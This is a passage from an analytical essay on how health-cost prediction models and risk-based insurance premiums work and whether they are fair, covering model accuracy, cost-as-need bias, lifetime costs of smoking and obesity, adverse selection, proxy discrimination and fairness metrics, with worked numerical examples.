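Some cost models use this year's diagnoses to explain this year's bills, which is useful for comparing hospitals or sharing out money afterwards. An insurer setting a premium has to forecast next year's bills instead. The first kind of model can use the diagnosis of a broken leg to explain the cost of treating it, but the insurer has to make its forecast before the leg breaks.

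Governments also use cost models. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare (the US public insurance scheme for older people), will keep using its 2024 model in 2027 to calculate risk scores for most private Medicare plans. The government pays a plan more when the score is higher, so a high predicted cost increases funding for the patient's care, and the patient does not have to repay it.

### How much the models explain

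The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in people's costs that a model accounts for. To calculate it, analysts divide the sum of the model's squared errors by the sum they would get from predicting the average cost for everyone, then subtract the result from 1. Predicting the average scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

Hileman and Steele tested 23 forecasting models by using the 2012 records of a million Americans to estimate what those people would cost in 2013, then comparing the estimates with the actual costs. The models explained between 8.6 and 24.8 per cent of the variation in costs between people (R²). The average error was between 91 and 109 per cent of the average cost, so in a pool where members cost 3,000 euros on average, a typical model's estimates would be wrong by an average of about 3,000 euros per member.

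Forecasts have improved since then. *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research* (van de Ven and van Kleef, 2024) reports that recent models reach an R² of about 0.30 to 0.35. Some of the progress comes from machine learning. In *Risk adjustment for regional healthcare funding allocations with ensemble methods*, the best method had an R² 25 per cent higher than ordinary linear regression, for example 0.25 instead of 0.20. Better data can help more than better methods. In *Impact of multimorbidity on healthcare costs in patients with type 2 diabetes*, a study of Chinese insurance claims, the patients' other illnesses alone gave an R² of 0.07 to 0.11. With age, sex and similar facts, it reached at most 0.20, and with the previous year's costs it rose to between 0.50 and 0.58.

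Higher R² values often come from easier tasks. *A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas* (Andriola, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) reports an R² of 0.535, but its model explains costs using data from the same year and caps each person's costs at $250,000. An insurer that used this figure to defend next year's premiums would be misleading its customers.

No model will reach an R² of 1, because accidents and new illnesses are partly unpredictable. Researchers using data from the 1970s thought the limit might be around 0.20 to 0.25, but later models have exceeded that range. Van de Ven and van Kleef stress that the limit for a particular population is usually unknown, and that R² is hard to compare between populations. R² also depends on prices. In one study they cite, a large cut in the price of kidney dialysis reduced R² from about 0.25 to 0.20, although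 the patients were as ill as before.

Flonner trained a model on US survey data from 2019 to 2021 and used it to forecast spending in 2022. The predicted total was only about 4 per cent too high, and the tenth of people whom the model ranked highest accounted for 40.3 per cent of actual spending. That is useful to a planner, but nearly 60 per cent of the money was spent on everybody else. The model also overestimated the average cost of a hospital stay by 57 per cent.

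Cost predictions are least accurate for the people with the most at stake. Morid and Liu Sheng's deep-learning model had an average error of 47 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the best earlier cost model they tested. Its error was about 29 per cent for relatively healthy patients and about 88 per cent for disabled patients. One patient with rheumatoid arthritis cost about 85 per cent more the following year, largely because the patient moved to a second type of treatment. In the United States in 2016, medicines of the first type cost an average of $717 a year, and those of the second type cost $35,896.

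### What a weak fit means for one person

Suppose a model predicts 6,000 euros for each of 100 applicants, and this is how their year turns out:

| Applicants | Actual cost of each (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 180,000 |
| 9 | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| 1 | 180,000 | 180,000 |

The total is 600,000 euros, so the average is exactly 6,000 and the insurer's accounts balance. But the model was right about only 30 people. Sixty people paid six times what they cost. The average error was 6,000 euros, or 100 per cent of the average cost, which is similar to the result in the 2016 comparison.

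The insurer may still have charged everyone fairly. People buy insurance because they might be the one who costs 180,000 euros, and if all 100 ran the same risk, each got fair value for 6,000 euros. But suppose 50 of them have a condition the model can't detect, so their real average is 9,000 euros and the other 50 average 3,000. The second group then pays double its expected cost, and could do so every year. The insurer's books look the same in both cases. A low R² can come from bad luck nobody could predict or from facts the model lacks, and the insurer can't tell which from the R² alone.

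Errors like these largely cancel out in big groups. In Hileman and Steele's tests, forecasts missed the average cost of random groups of 10,000 people by only about 3 per cent. An insurer can therefore have good reason to trust its model when setting a budget, but much less reason to trust the model's prediction for the smoker.

An insurer may also charge the customer for the uncertainty in a prediction. In *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks*, Rensink, Schermer and Bolt (2026) discuss life and disability insurance for people with an inherited disease. They imagine a test predicting that someone's symptoms will start between the ages of 48 and 53. A cautious insurer could price the policy as though symptoms will start at 48. They expect personalised predictions to be less accurate than today's tests for a single faulty gene, and warn that such caution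 could raise premiums or leave people without cover.

### Looking further ahead

Many claims about lifestyle concern the distant future, for which cost models are less useful. Some newer models predict illnesses instead of costs. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted the technology behind chatbots to build one called Delphi-2M. They trained it on the health records of 402,799 people in the UK Biobank, a large research project, and on data about their sex, weight, smoking and drinking. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases.

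The researchers tested how well Delphi-2M distinguishes people who go on to get a disease from people of the same age and sex who don't. They used the AUC, which is the probability that, given one person from each group, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who gets the disease. Guessing would score 0.5. Delphi-2M averages about 0.76, falling to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It predicts heart disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors already use, but predicts diabetes less well than a single blood test.

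A harder test simulated what would happen to people after the age of 60. In the first year, 17 per cent of the simulated diagnoses were correct. Twenty years on, less than 14 per cent were correct, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for predictions based on age and sex alone. By then a person's medical history and habits added very little accuracy. Shmatko and colleagues say that chance strongly affects any one person's future, and that the predictions are compatible with a range of outcomes.

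To turn such a forecast into a cost, an insurer would also have to guess what treatments will exist in 20 years and what they will cost. Delphi-2M couldn't have made the prediction about the night-shift worker, because it takes weight as an input and doesn't forecast it.

### Predicting a cost without finding its cause

Even an accurate prediction may not show what a habit costs. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the patterns in their model as causes that someone could act on to change a person's health.

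*Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (Flamholz, Tracy and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the events likely to appear next in a patient's records and uses these forecasts to predict heart attacks. A forecast that a patient would be weighed or have a cholesterol test lowered the predicted risk of a heart attack. Being weighed doesn't prevent heart attacks, but patients who have regular check-ups may also get better care or differ in some other way.

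A habit can mislead in the same way. Suppose that smoking adds 1,000 euros a year to a person's costs, and that non-smokers cost 5,000 euros a year if they have dangerous jobs and 2,000 if they work in offices. If 80 per cent of smokers but only 20 per cent of non-smokers have dangerous jobs, and the rest work in offices, smokers will cost 5,400 euros on average and non-smokers 2,600. A model with data on smoking but not on jobs will predict a difference of 2,800 euros. An insurer that charged smokers this much extra would be charging them 1,000 euros for smoking and 1,800 for the jobs they tend to have.

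Adding more data doesn't always help. If the model also includes a smoker's diagnosis of chronic bronchitis, smoking may add almost nothing to the predicted cost, because the diagnosis already accounts for most of the extra cost. But if smoking caused the bronchitis, the model understates what smoking costs. And if many people stop smoking because they have just had a heart attack, recent quitters will look more expensive than smokers, and a crude pricing rule would penalise people for quitting.

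To work out what a smoker's habit costs, an insurer needs to estimate what he would cost if he didn't smoke. It can compare him with similar non-smokers, but it must not match them on illnesses that smoking causes. Forecasting his costs doesn't require this comparison, so a high R² is no evidence that anyone has made it.

Flamholz and colleagues at the company Zephyr AI studied about 194,000 overweight Americans without diabetes, cancer or recent heart trouble. Their model predicted heart-related costs moderately well, with an R² of 0.22, but barely predicted total medical costs, with an R² of 0.01. When they ranked the patients by body mass index instead, the quarter with the highest index accounted for 22.7 per cent of the costs, slightly less than a random quarter would have. Everyone in the study was overweight, so this doesn't show that weight is irrelevant to cost in general, but it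 gives insurers little support for raising premiums with each extra kilo.

### When spending stands in for need

A cost model can also be wrong about a whole group of people even when it predicts its target correctly. The best-known case is in a 2019 paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. A large US hospital used commercial software to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex needs. The software, which didn't use race, predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that the most expensive patients would most need help.

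Black patients with a given number of chronic illnesses cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The software therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If the software had treated equally sick patients equally, the Black share of those enrolled would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

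The software predicted costs fairly accurately for both groups. The mistake was using cost to measure need. When the researchers and the manufacturer trained the software to predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

If an insurer used the same scores to set premiums, the error would instead favour patients who couldn't get care, because their predicted costs would be low. Their premiums might then rise when they found a doctor. Two equally ill people who smoke the same amount could pay different surcharges because one lives near a good hospital.

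Developers can now choose models such as Delphi-2M that predict diagnoses instead of spending. But a diagnosis also depends on seeing a doctor. Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M predicts diseases recorded only in hospitals about ten times as often for people who already have some other hospital record. Some of these people are sicker, but the researchers think part of the effect comes from gaps in the data.

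Payment models still predict spending, which makes sense when the payments are meant to cover a health plan's bills. Newer work on these models has reduced a different bias, which affects people with rare diagnoses. Andriola and colleagues found that predictions based on the US insurance marketplace's disease categories were $1,927 a year too low on average for these people. Their own model's predictions were $73 too high.

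### The cost of a year and the cost of a life

The costs discussed so far cover one year, and over a year smokers and very overweight people usually cost more than others. Their lifetime costs can be lower, because people who die early stop needing care.

In *The Health Care Costs of Smoking* (1997), Barendregt, Bonneux and van der Maas used Dutch data to compare smokers' and non-smokers' health costs, both at a given age and over a lifetime. At a given age, smokers cost up to 40 per cent more. But over a lifetime a male smoker cost about $72,700 and a male non-smoker $83,400, and female smokers also cost less than female non-smokers. If every smoker quit, health spending would fall at first, but after 15 years it would be higher than if they had kept smoking.

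Van Baal, Polder and colleagues extended the comparison to obesity in *Lifetime Medical Costs of Obesity* (2008), also for the Netherlands. They modelled three groups from the age of 20:

| Group | Further years of life | Medical costs from age 20 (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers of healthy weight | 64.4 | 281,000 |
| Obese non-smokers | 59.9 | 250,000 |
| Smokers | 57.4 | 220,000 |

The obese group had the highest annual costs until age 56. Over their lifetimes, however, its members cost 31,000 euros less per person than those in the healthy group, who lived long enough to need years of care for other conditions.

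*The Lifetime Medical Cost Burden of Overweight and Obesity* (Finkelstein and colleagues, 2008) found instead that obese young adults in the United States would generally cost more over their lives than people of normal weight. Part of the disagreement may come from *discounting*, which gives money less weight the further off it is. At 3 per cent a year, 10,000 euros of nursing care in 40 years' time counts as about 3,100 euros today. Discounting therefore reduces the bills of people who live to 90 much more than those of people who fall ill at 50.

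Medical care is also only one of the costs people share. In *The Taxes of Sin* (1989), Manning, Keeler and colleagues added up what American smokers and drinkers cost others through things such as shared health insurance, pensions and fires. Non-smokers helped to pay for smokers' medical care, but smokers died sooner and so used less of the pensions and nursing home care they had helped to fund. Smokers' net cost to others was about 15 cents a packet, less than the average tax of 37 cents. Alcohol taxes covered only about half of what drinkers cost other people.

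Tiihonen and colleagues (2012), in *The net effect of smoking on healthcare and welfare costs*, followed nearly 2,000 men in eastern Finland and got four different answers from the same group:

| What the study counts | Average smoker compared with average non-smoker |
|---|---|
| Health care per year of life | 1,600 euros more expensive |
| Health care over the whole study | 4,700 euros cheaper |
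| All public spending and revenue | 133,800 euros cheaper |
| The same, with each lost year of healthy life valued at 22,200 euros | 70,200 euros more expensive |

Most of the saving in the third row comes from pensions that the smokers didn't live to collect.

These figures weaken the luck egalitarian argument that the skier or the smoker should pay because otherwise other people will have to. If a smoker saves other people money over his lifetime, there may be no cost for him to cover. By the same reasoning, a careful non-smoker who lives to 95 should pay extra for her long life. Hardly anybody wants that, which suggests that many supporters of lifestyle penalties care about something other than net cost.

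An insurer can answer that it doesn't run the pension system. It sells cover for a year at a time, and it has to pay the smoker's higher bills this year even if the state later saves on his pension. This is a fair reply from a private insurer worried about its members' premiums, but a government that charges smokers on behalf of "the taxpayer" can't give the same reply, because the taxpayer pays for pensions too.

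### Lost work, harm to others and lost life

Some people think these sums understate what smokers cost others, because they omit losses such as the wages of people too ill to work. But most of those wages would have gone to the worker and his family. If a man earning 40,000 euros a year and paying 12,000 in tax becomes too ill to work, other people lose the 12,000, plus any benefits he now receives. A study may be right to count the full 40,000 as a cost to society, but not as a cost to everyone else.

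Harm to others is a stronger objection. Smoke affects people who never chose to smoke, and drunk drivers kill pedestrians. Manning and colleagues did not count costs within the smoker's family as costs to others, which is hard to accept when the person breathing the smoke is a child. Counting these harms would raise the cost of smoking, possibly by a lot. But a surcharge on the smoker's health insurance goes to the insurer's other members, who may never have breathed his smoke.

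The largest item is usually the value of lost life. In 2025 the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated for Nesta, a British charity, that excess weight costs the United Kingdom about £126 billion a year. More than half was the value of the health and years of life that overweight people lose, and only about a tenth was the cost of treating them in the National Health Service. Similarly, the Finnish smokers became a cost rather than a saving only when the researchers included the value of their lost years.

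That loss is an excellent reason to help people stop smoking, and may well be the most important one. But the smoker has already borne it, so charging him for it as well would make him compensate other people for his own early death.

### What "will cost the rest of us" has to mean

Suppose the insurer tells the smoker that he will cost its other members 3,000 euros. He can reasonably ask who those members are, over what period they will pay, whether the insurer has subtracted anything he saves them, and whom it is comparing him with. As with the skier, the amount his habit adds differs from the gap between him and the average member, and might be only 2,000 euros. If he stopped today, the saving might be smaller still, at least at first, because some of the damage is already done.

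The insurer could defend the claim, for example, that his smoking since the age of 14 will add 2,000 euros on average to what its members pay for his care over the next 12 months, though his actual bills could be close to nothing or many times higher. Even this claim requires a study of what smoking causes as well as a forecast, and it doesn't show whether he is a burden on taxpayers over his lifetime.

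The insurer can't yet make this kind of claim about the night-shift worker. It doesn't know whether she will gain weight, how much of any extra cost would come from the weight rather than from working nights, or whether gaining weight would raise or lower what she costs other people over her lifetime.

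## Fair premiums: pricing by risk or sharing it

An insurer can defend the night-shift worker's surcharge without claiming anything about her behaviour. It can say that people like her cost 6,000 euros a year on average, so 6,000 euros is a fair price for her cover. Insurers call this principle *actuarial fairness*. Landes (2015), in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, describes it as requiring premiums to match people's expected losses as closely as possible. An insurer following it would therefore charge the applicant with high cholesterol extra, although a luck egalitarian would not.

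### How the price is worked out

For one possible loss, the formula is:

premium = probability of the loss × size of the loss + expenses

Covering the skier's 1 in 20 chance of an 80,000-euro fall costs 4,000 euros, and his ordinary care brings the total to 6,000. If the insurer adds 10 per cent for staff, offices and profit, he pays 6,600. (The examples below leave expenses out.)

Nobody can check this price against the skier's own risk, because what he has cost the insurer by the end of the year depends partly on luck. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, explains that insurers can only estimate a person's risk from a group he belongs to, and everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose men of the skier's age cost 2,500 euros on average, those who ski off-piste cost 6,000, and off-piste skiers who have taken an avalanche course cost 4,500. If he has taken the course,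 he belongs to all three groups, and all three averages may be correct. The smallest group describes him most specifically, but the smaller the group, the fewer past customers the insurer has to estimate from.

Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, argues instead that a fair price is one the insurer and customer agree on when they are equally uncertain about the insured event. By this standard, an accurate price could still be unfair, because the insurer may have learned something from its model that the customer doesn't know. Actuaries are expected to act "fairly" under their code of conduct, but the profession has no official definition of the word, according to the Society of Actuaries' *Challenges and Opportunities with Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Life Insurance Processes*.

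### The case for pricing by risk

If an insurer charges 3,000 euros to someone who is expected to cost 1,000, it takes 2,000 euros from her for other people's care, and she may never have agreed to help them. Pricing by risk avoids this and shows people what their habits cost. *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, by Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz, lists encouraging people to reduce their risks among the reasons insurers sort their customers.

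This second argument works only for risks that people can change. Pantin (2025), in *Premium Justice*, points out that in most real disputes, people disagree about how much control anyone has over the trait in question. The argument works best in cases like skydiving, where insurers have little need for it because hardly anyone objects to the higher premium.

Pantin also doubts the slogan that everyone should carry their own weight. Many businesses charge all customers the same price even though some cost more to serve, and nobody thinks this wrongs the customers who cost less.

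Pantin argues from equality in defence of risk pricing, which is unusual. Landes connects actuarial fairness with the question of how people who cooperate should divide the gains and burdens. Most egalitarians focus on the burdens, which here are the premiums, while Pantin focuses on the gains.

Charles, who has a genetic disease, expects $5,000 of medical costs this year, and David expects $3,500. Both dislike uncertainty and would pay 25 per cent more than their expected costs to be insured, so Charles would pay up to $6,250 and David up to $4,375. If both pay the average expected cost, $4,250, Charles gains $2,000 compared with the most he would have paid, and David gains only $125. Under risk pricing, each pays his own expected cost, so Charles gains $1,250 and David $875. Pantin thinks the two men have an equal claim to the gains, because the insurance works only if both join, and risk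 pricing comes closer than the shared premium to dividing those gains equally.

The arithmetic is right, but it measures benefit in an odd way. Charles gains more from the common price because he would be worse off than David without insurance. Suppose each man earns $30,000. After paying the common price, both have $25,750 left. Under risk pricing, Charles has $25,000 left and David has $26,500. Risk pricing makes their gains from insurance more equal but leaves them with less equal amounts to live on.

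Pantin accepts that society may owe Charles something, but thinks it should pay him through taxes and benefits. Pantin also concedes that applying the argument rigorously "would be difficult to stomach", since it would allow higher prices based on race, sex or genes.

### A pool that loses its healthy members

The most practical argument for risk pricing is that it keeps customers from leaving the insurance pool. Suppose an insurer has four customers. Ida is expected to cost 1,000 euros a year, Karl 2,000, Lena 3,000 and Otto 6,000. Each will pay up to 1.5 times their own expected cost, which is 1,500 euros for Ida, 3,000 for Karl, 4,500 for Lena and 9,000 for Otto. The insurer charges everyone the same price, which economists call *community rating*, and sets it to cover the members' costs.

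| Members | Total cost (euros) | Price for each (euros) | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida, Karl, Lena, Otto | 12,000 | 3,000 | Ida |
| Karl, Lena, Otto | 11,000 | 3,667 | Karl |
| Lena, Otto | 9,000 | 4,500 | Nobody |

Ida and Karl end up uninsured, although both would have paid more than it cost to insure them. Lena is already paying the most she is willing to pay, so another small increase would make her drop out and leave Otto as the only person insured.

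The insurer could stop this by charging each person their own expected cost, but rougher pricing would also work. If it can tell the two cheaper customers from the two more expensive ones, it can charge Ida and Karl 1,500 euros each and Lena and Otto 4,500. All four then buy, and Otto still pays 1,500 less than he costs. Pantin makes the general point that rough classes are often enough to keep a pool from collapsing, because people will pay something extra for security. Many customers also keep their insurance out of habit, and real markets seldom collapse as the theory predicts.

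It may even be worth accepting that a few people will drop their insurance. The University of Kent's *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* argues that limits on risk pricing can lead to more risk being insured, provided they don't drive too many people away. Suppose 100 people have expected costs of 2,000 euros each and another 100 have expected costs of 4,000. If each group is charged its own expected cost and half of each group buys, insurers cover 300,000 euros of expected losses. If everyone is charged the same price, perhaps 40 of the first group and 60 of the second will buy, at 3,200 euros each. Insurers still cover 100 people, but they now cover 320,000 euros of expected losses because more of the people likely to need care have insurance.

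### When everyone has to buy

A law requiring all four customers to buy keeps the price at 3,000 euros only if the penalty for refusing is big enough. Ida values the cover at 1,500 euros, so she would rather pay any fine below 1,500 than buy it for 3,000. With a fine of 500 euros she leaves, and the price rises to 3,667. Karl, who values his cover at 3,000, then leaves too. The Health Care Blog describes a weakly enforced duty to buy insurance as a possible Achilles heel of community rating.

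A duty to buy isn't enough where insurers compete, because each would rather have Ida than Otto. If they can set their own prices, one will soon offer Ida cover for a little over 1,000 euros. The law therefore also has to require a common price and make insurers accept everybody. An insurer with many members like Otto will need extra money, which is roughly what Medicare gives private plans based on their members' risk scores.

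Another way is to let insurers charge by risk and have the state subsidise people with high premiums. Otto's policy would cost 6,000 euros, and taxpayers might cover half of it. Pantin prefers to help people through taxes, because a market where people have to buy is hardly a market, and because legislators should decide openly who gives money to whom. Kyle Logue and Ronen Avraham, whose work Pantin discusses, see an advantage in using insurance instead. If insurers can't charge extra for a dangerous gene, other people's premiums automatically rise to cover the carriers' extra costs, and no official has to identify the carriers or work out what they deserve.

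Compulsion solves the problem of people leaving. It doesn't settle whether Ida should have to pay 2,000 euros more than she costs.

### Whether people own their good health

The philosopher Norman Daniels took up that question when American insurers were turning away people with HIV. Clifford and Iuculano, who defended the insurers, had argued in 1987 that companies had a responsibility to charge by risk, since healthier customers would otherwise pay for sicker ones. If their argument was right, fairness required insurers to exclude people with HIV.

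Daniels (1990), in *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic*, argues that a premium can match someone's risk exactly and still be unjust. He says that insurers who infer justice from accuracy must also assume that people are entitled to profit from any of their individual traits, including a low chance of falling ill. Hardly anyone believes this about race or sex, even when either would bring an advantage in the market. Daniels thinks that health care matters because illness limits the kinds of life a person can lead, and that a society that owes its members fair opportunities must share the cost of protecting those opportunities.

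He also questions how seriously insurers take their own principle. If Ida were entitled to a price that reflects her risk, insurers might have to pay for research to discover that risk, or at least use every test already available. In practice, they look for differences in risk when doing so is profitable. Ida is then entitled to benefit from her good health only if some company can profit from identifying it, which doesn't sound like a basic principle of justice.

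According to Daniels, actuarial fairness would be little more than bookkeeping in a just system that mixed public and private insurance. Suppose Otto moves to a public scheme and the other three stay in a compulsory private pool at one price. They now pay 2,000 euros each and may think they have escaped his costs. But if Otto also pays 2,000, and the state raises the missing 4,000 through an equal tax on all four, everyone pays 3,000 as before. (Daniels would prefer a tax based on income, which would change who pays but not the fact that the healthy help Otto.)

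Daniels doesn't think his argument changes much when people bring risks on themselves. He notes that we seldom ask to penalise people who like risky sports, and he suspects that much of the talk about self-imposed risk in the HIV epidemic was a cover for prejudice. He would consider rewards for healthier behaviour but not penalties. But that distinction is hard to maintain in a premium. If an insurer charges smokers 3,600 euros and everybody else 3,000, it can call the 600-euro difference a penalty for smoking or a discount for not smoking, and the smoker pays the same either way.

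Heath (2007), in *Reasonable Restrictions on Underwriting*, takes a position between Daniels and the insurers. He rejects the three main arguments that risk-based premiums are unjust, but he also thinks the usual defenders of these premiums demand more freedom for insurers than most other businesses have. He defends a limited right to price by risk, with exceptions where important social goods are at stake. He is wary of using the market for general redistribution. In a passage Pantin quotes, he says that doing so is "essentially to argue that there should not be a marketplace".

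That is a good objection to making an insurer sell cheap cover for yachts. It applies less clearly to health care, since many countries have decided that basic health insurance shouldn't be sold in an ordinary market. Heath's own exceptions could also be wide enough to include it. In a later paper with L. Chad Horne, *A Market Failures Approach to Justice in Health*, he tries to base a theory of justice in health on market failures, without relying on a commitment to equal access. Someone could therefore reject Daniels's egalitarianism and still want the state to stop insurers from charging Otto 6,000 euros.

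### What insurers mean by solidarity

Insurers sometimes say that risk pricing is a form of *solidarity*, the sharing of costs among members of a group. The sociologists Turo-Kimmo Lehtonen and Jyri Liukko distinguish several kinds. In *chance solidarity*, people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck. If 20 skiers each have a 1 in 20 chance of a fall that costs 80,000 euros, each pays 4,000 euros, which covers the one fall expected among them. In *risk solidarity*, people with low risks help pay for people with high ones, as Ida does when she pays 3,000 euros. In *income solidarity*, better-off people pay more.

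Baumann points out that chance solidarity doesn't require anyone to care about anyone else. Each skier joins because he would rather lose 4,000 euros for certain than risk losing 80,000. Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx, quoted by Rensink and colleagues, instead define solidarity as "shared practices reflecting a collective commitment" to carry costs in order to help others. An insurer that charges Otto 6,000 euros practises chance solidarity, but not solidarity in Prainsack and Buyx's sense.

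A better model widens the gap between the two. Braun observes that European health systems developed on the assumption that nobody knows whether, when or how badly they will need care. Someone who might turn out to be like Otto has a selfish reason, as well as a moral one, to share Otto's costs. Once she learns from a model that she is like Ida, she has only the moral reason. Rensink and colleagues worry that as personal risks become easier to identify, people will come to think of solidarity in the insurers' technical sense.

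Braun calls the resulting problems *solidarity gaps*. The first is that others usually help pay for a person's care once she has symptoms and a diagnosis, but a prediction comes before either. If a model predicts a 70 per cent chance that someone will have dementia within six months, it isn't clear whether other people should already pay for her care. The second gap concerns who may use the prediction. Braun proposes that health institutions decide in advance which predictions they will ignore. He objects to giving predictions to insurers partly because it would deny the reasons for treating some people differently, such as those with disabilities or those drawn to dangerous sports.

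The first gap could work in the night-shift worker's favour. If other members accept that a prediction is a reason to help, they might respond to the 6,000-euro estimate by paying for a dietitian or lobbying for better shifts instead of charging her more.

### Finer classes and tracked behaviour

The two rough classes, at 1,500 and 4,500 euros, kept all four customers insured, but competition makes them hard to maintain. A rival whose model can distinguish Ida from Karl will offer her cover for 1,100 euros, and Karl's insurer, left with him alone in that class, has to charge him 2,000. Another company does the same with Lena, and Otto's price rises to 6,000. Since all four already had insurance, this competition only changes how much each of them pays.

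Pantin notes that insurers stop refining their risk classes when further detail costs more than it earns. AI lowers that cost, because software can sort through thousands of facts that would once have taken an underwriter days. So insurers will probably refine their classes well beyond what the pool needs.

Insurers can also base prices on what customers do. Evgeny Ilyin, a board member at the Russian insurer Rosgosstrakh, told Kommersant that insurers used to rely on group traits, mostly linked to social and economic position, but now make most decisions from data on the individual customer. The sociologists Gert Meyers and Ine Van Hoyweghen call the idea behind such pricing "behaviour-based fairness".

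The idea is attractive because a steelworker who exercises and doesn't smoke no longer has to pay for other steelworkers, and a smoker who quits could see his premium fall within months. But the insurer still has to use other people's data to estimate what someone who walks 4,000 steps a day is likely to cost. It also can't tell from a customer's own data what she chose, since a night-shift worker's watch will show short, irregular sleep even though her employer sets her hours.

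### When other data bring a trait back

Removing a trait from the data often doesn't stop it from affecting the price, because other data can act as a *proxy*, or stand-in, for it. Insurers used proxies long before they used AI. In the 1980s one company sent its agents an "AIDS profile", which urged them to separate out applications from single men in jobs such as hairdressing and antique dealing. Other insurers used postcodes or living arrangements. Daniels thinks this was wrong even if the profile was accurate, because it seriously harmed a group that already faced heavy discrimination.

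Schwarcz (2023), in *Towards A Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti Discrimination Law*, suggests that insurance practices that burden protected groups more than others may amount to *proxy discrimination*, even when the insurer doesn't intend it. In work with Anya Prince, he uses the term for cases where a neutral-looking fact is useful to the insurer at least partly because it correlates with a trait the insurer isn't supposed to use.

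Suppose the law stops an insurer from asking about inherited high cholesterol. Of its 1,000 members, 100 have the condition and cost 6,000 euros a year each, and the other 900 cost 2,000 each. In each group, 90 people buy a cholesterol-lowering spread, and the insurer buys shopping records that show who they are. The 180 buyers cost 4,000 euros on average and everybody else about 2,050. A model trained on these records will therefore add nearly 2,000 euros to a buyer's predicted cost, although buying the spread doesn't raise the insurer's costs.

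Most people with the condition now pay extra for it after all. Ninety healthy people who like the spread also pay the surcharge, while ten people with the condition avoid it because they don't buy the spread. The insurer may even call the surcharge a charge for diet.

The insurer can correct this, but only by collecting the trait it isn't supposed to use. If it knew who had the condition, it would find that buyers and non-buyers in each group cost the same, and would drop the spread from its calculation. It could then share the cost of the condition among everyone, at 2,400 euros each. Deleting the trait, which Baumann calls "group-blind personalization", doesn't prevent the model from reconstructing it from the other data.

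### The price of keeping quiet

Many insurers make tracking voluntary. This sounds harmless, but a discount for some members can turn into pressure on the rest.

Suppose Ida, Karl, Lena and Otto have to buy insurance, so none of them can leave. The insurer starts with a common price of 3,000 euros and offers to charge anyone who shares their data only their own expected cost. Ida accepts and saves 2,000 euros. The other three have an average expected cost of 3,667 euros, so that becomes the price for people who don't share. Karl accepts, the price rises to 4,500 euros, and Lena accepts. Otto never shares his data, but the insurer still charges him 6,000 euros because it knows that anyone with a lower expected cost would have shared theirs.

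The legal scholar Scott Peppet has called this process "unraveling". Prices rise in the same steps as when healthy members left the pool, but this time compulsory cover doesn't help. Only a rule against using the data, or against charging different prices, would protect Otto.

People who simply value their privacy suffer too. Suppose each of the four would give up 1,600 euros a year to avoid being tracked. Ida still shares her data because she saves 2,000 euros, and Karl does because he saves 1,667. Lena would save only 1,500, so she keeps her data private and pays 4,500 euros, the average of her cost and Otto's, because the insurer can't tell whether someone is protecting their privacy or hiding a high risk.

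Rensink and colleagues see a similar danger with predictive tests for inherited disease. If a good result brings a cheaper policy, people may feel they have to take the test, even though some would much rather not know. The cheaper policy matters a good deal when a bank requires life insurance for a mortgage.

### Why the fairness tests disagree

Computer scientists have proposed three main kinds of test for whether a model treats groups fairly, and an insurer that prices purely by risk will usually fail two of them.

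Suppose 1,000 day workers and 1,000 night workers buy insurance. Each person makes either no claim in a year or one claim of 20,000 euros. Premiums are actuarially fair, so low-risk people, who have a 10 per cent chance of a claim, pay 2,000 euros, and high-risk people, who have a 30 per cent chance, pay 6,000. Of the day workers, 750 are low-risk and 250 are high-risk. Of the night workers, 250 are low-risk and 750 are high-risk.

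| Test | What it compares | Day workers (euros) | Night workers (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Average premium | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Separation | Average premium of people who had no claims | 2,824 | 4,800 |
| Sufficiency | Average claims of people who paid 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

*Independence* fails because it requires the two groups to pay the same average premium, and night workers paid more. *Separation*, which Heidari and colleagues discussed as equality of odds, requires people with the same outcome for the year to pay the same average premium in both groups. It fails too, as night workers who made no claims paid on average nearly 2,000 euros more than day workers who made none, because more of them had been at high risk. Only *sufficiency* holds, since people who paid the same premium had the same average claims in both groups.

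Baumann argues, in work with Michele Loi, that sufficiency is the right test for private insurance. If women and men each pay 800 dollars but the men's expected claims are twice as high, the insurer is like a baker who sells men twice as much bread for the same money. Baumann rejects separation because insurance exists so that people don't pay according to how their year turned out. That seems right, because a night worker who had no claims was lucky, and the insurer couldn't have known she would be.

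The argument against independence is weaker for health insurance. Baumann assumes that insurers owe their customers only chance solidarity, but allows that health insurance may also call for risk solidarity. If all 2,000 workers paid 4,000 euros each, independence and separation would hold. Sufficiency would fail, because night workers would claim 5,000 euros on average and day workers 3,000. By the baker's standard, this cheats the day workers. A supporter of risk solidarity would say that the day workers are helping people with worse prospects, as they should.

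Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, argue that prominent fairness tests suit decisions about what people deserve, but fail when the aim is to make people more equal or to give priority to the worst off. They recommend separating the prediction from the decision. An insurer could then predict night workers' costs as accurately as possible and still charge them the same as everyone else.

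## What insurance and AI law lets insurers charge for

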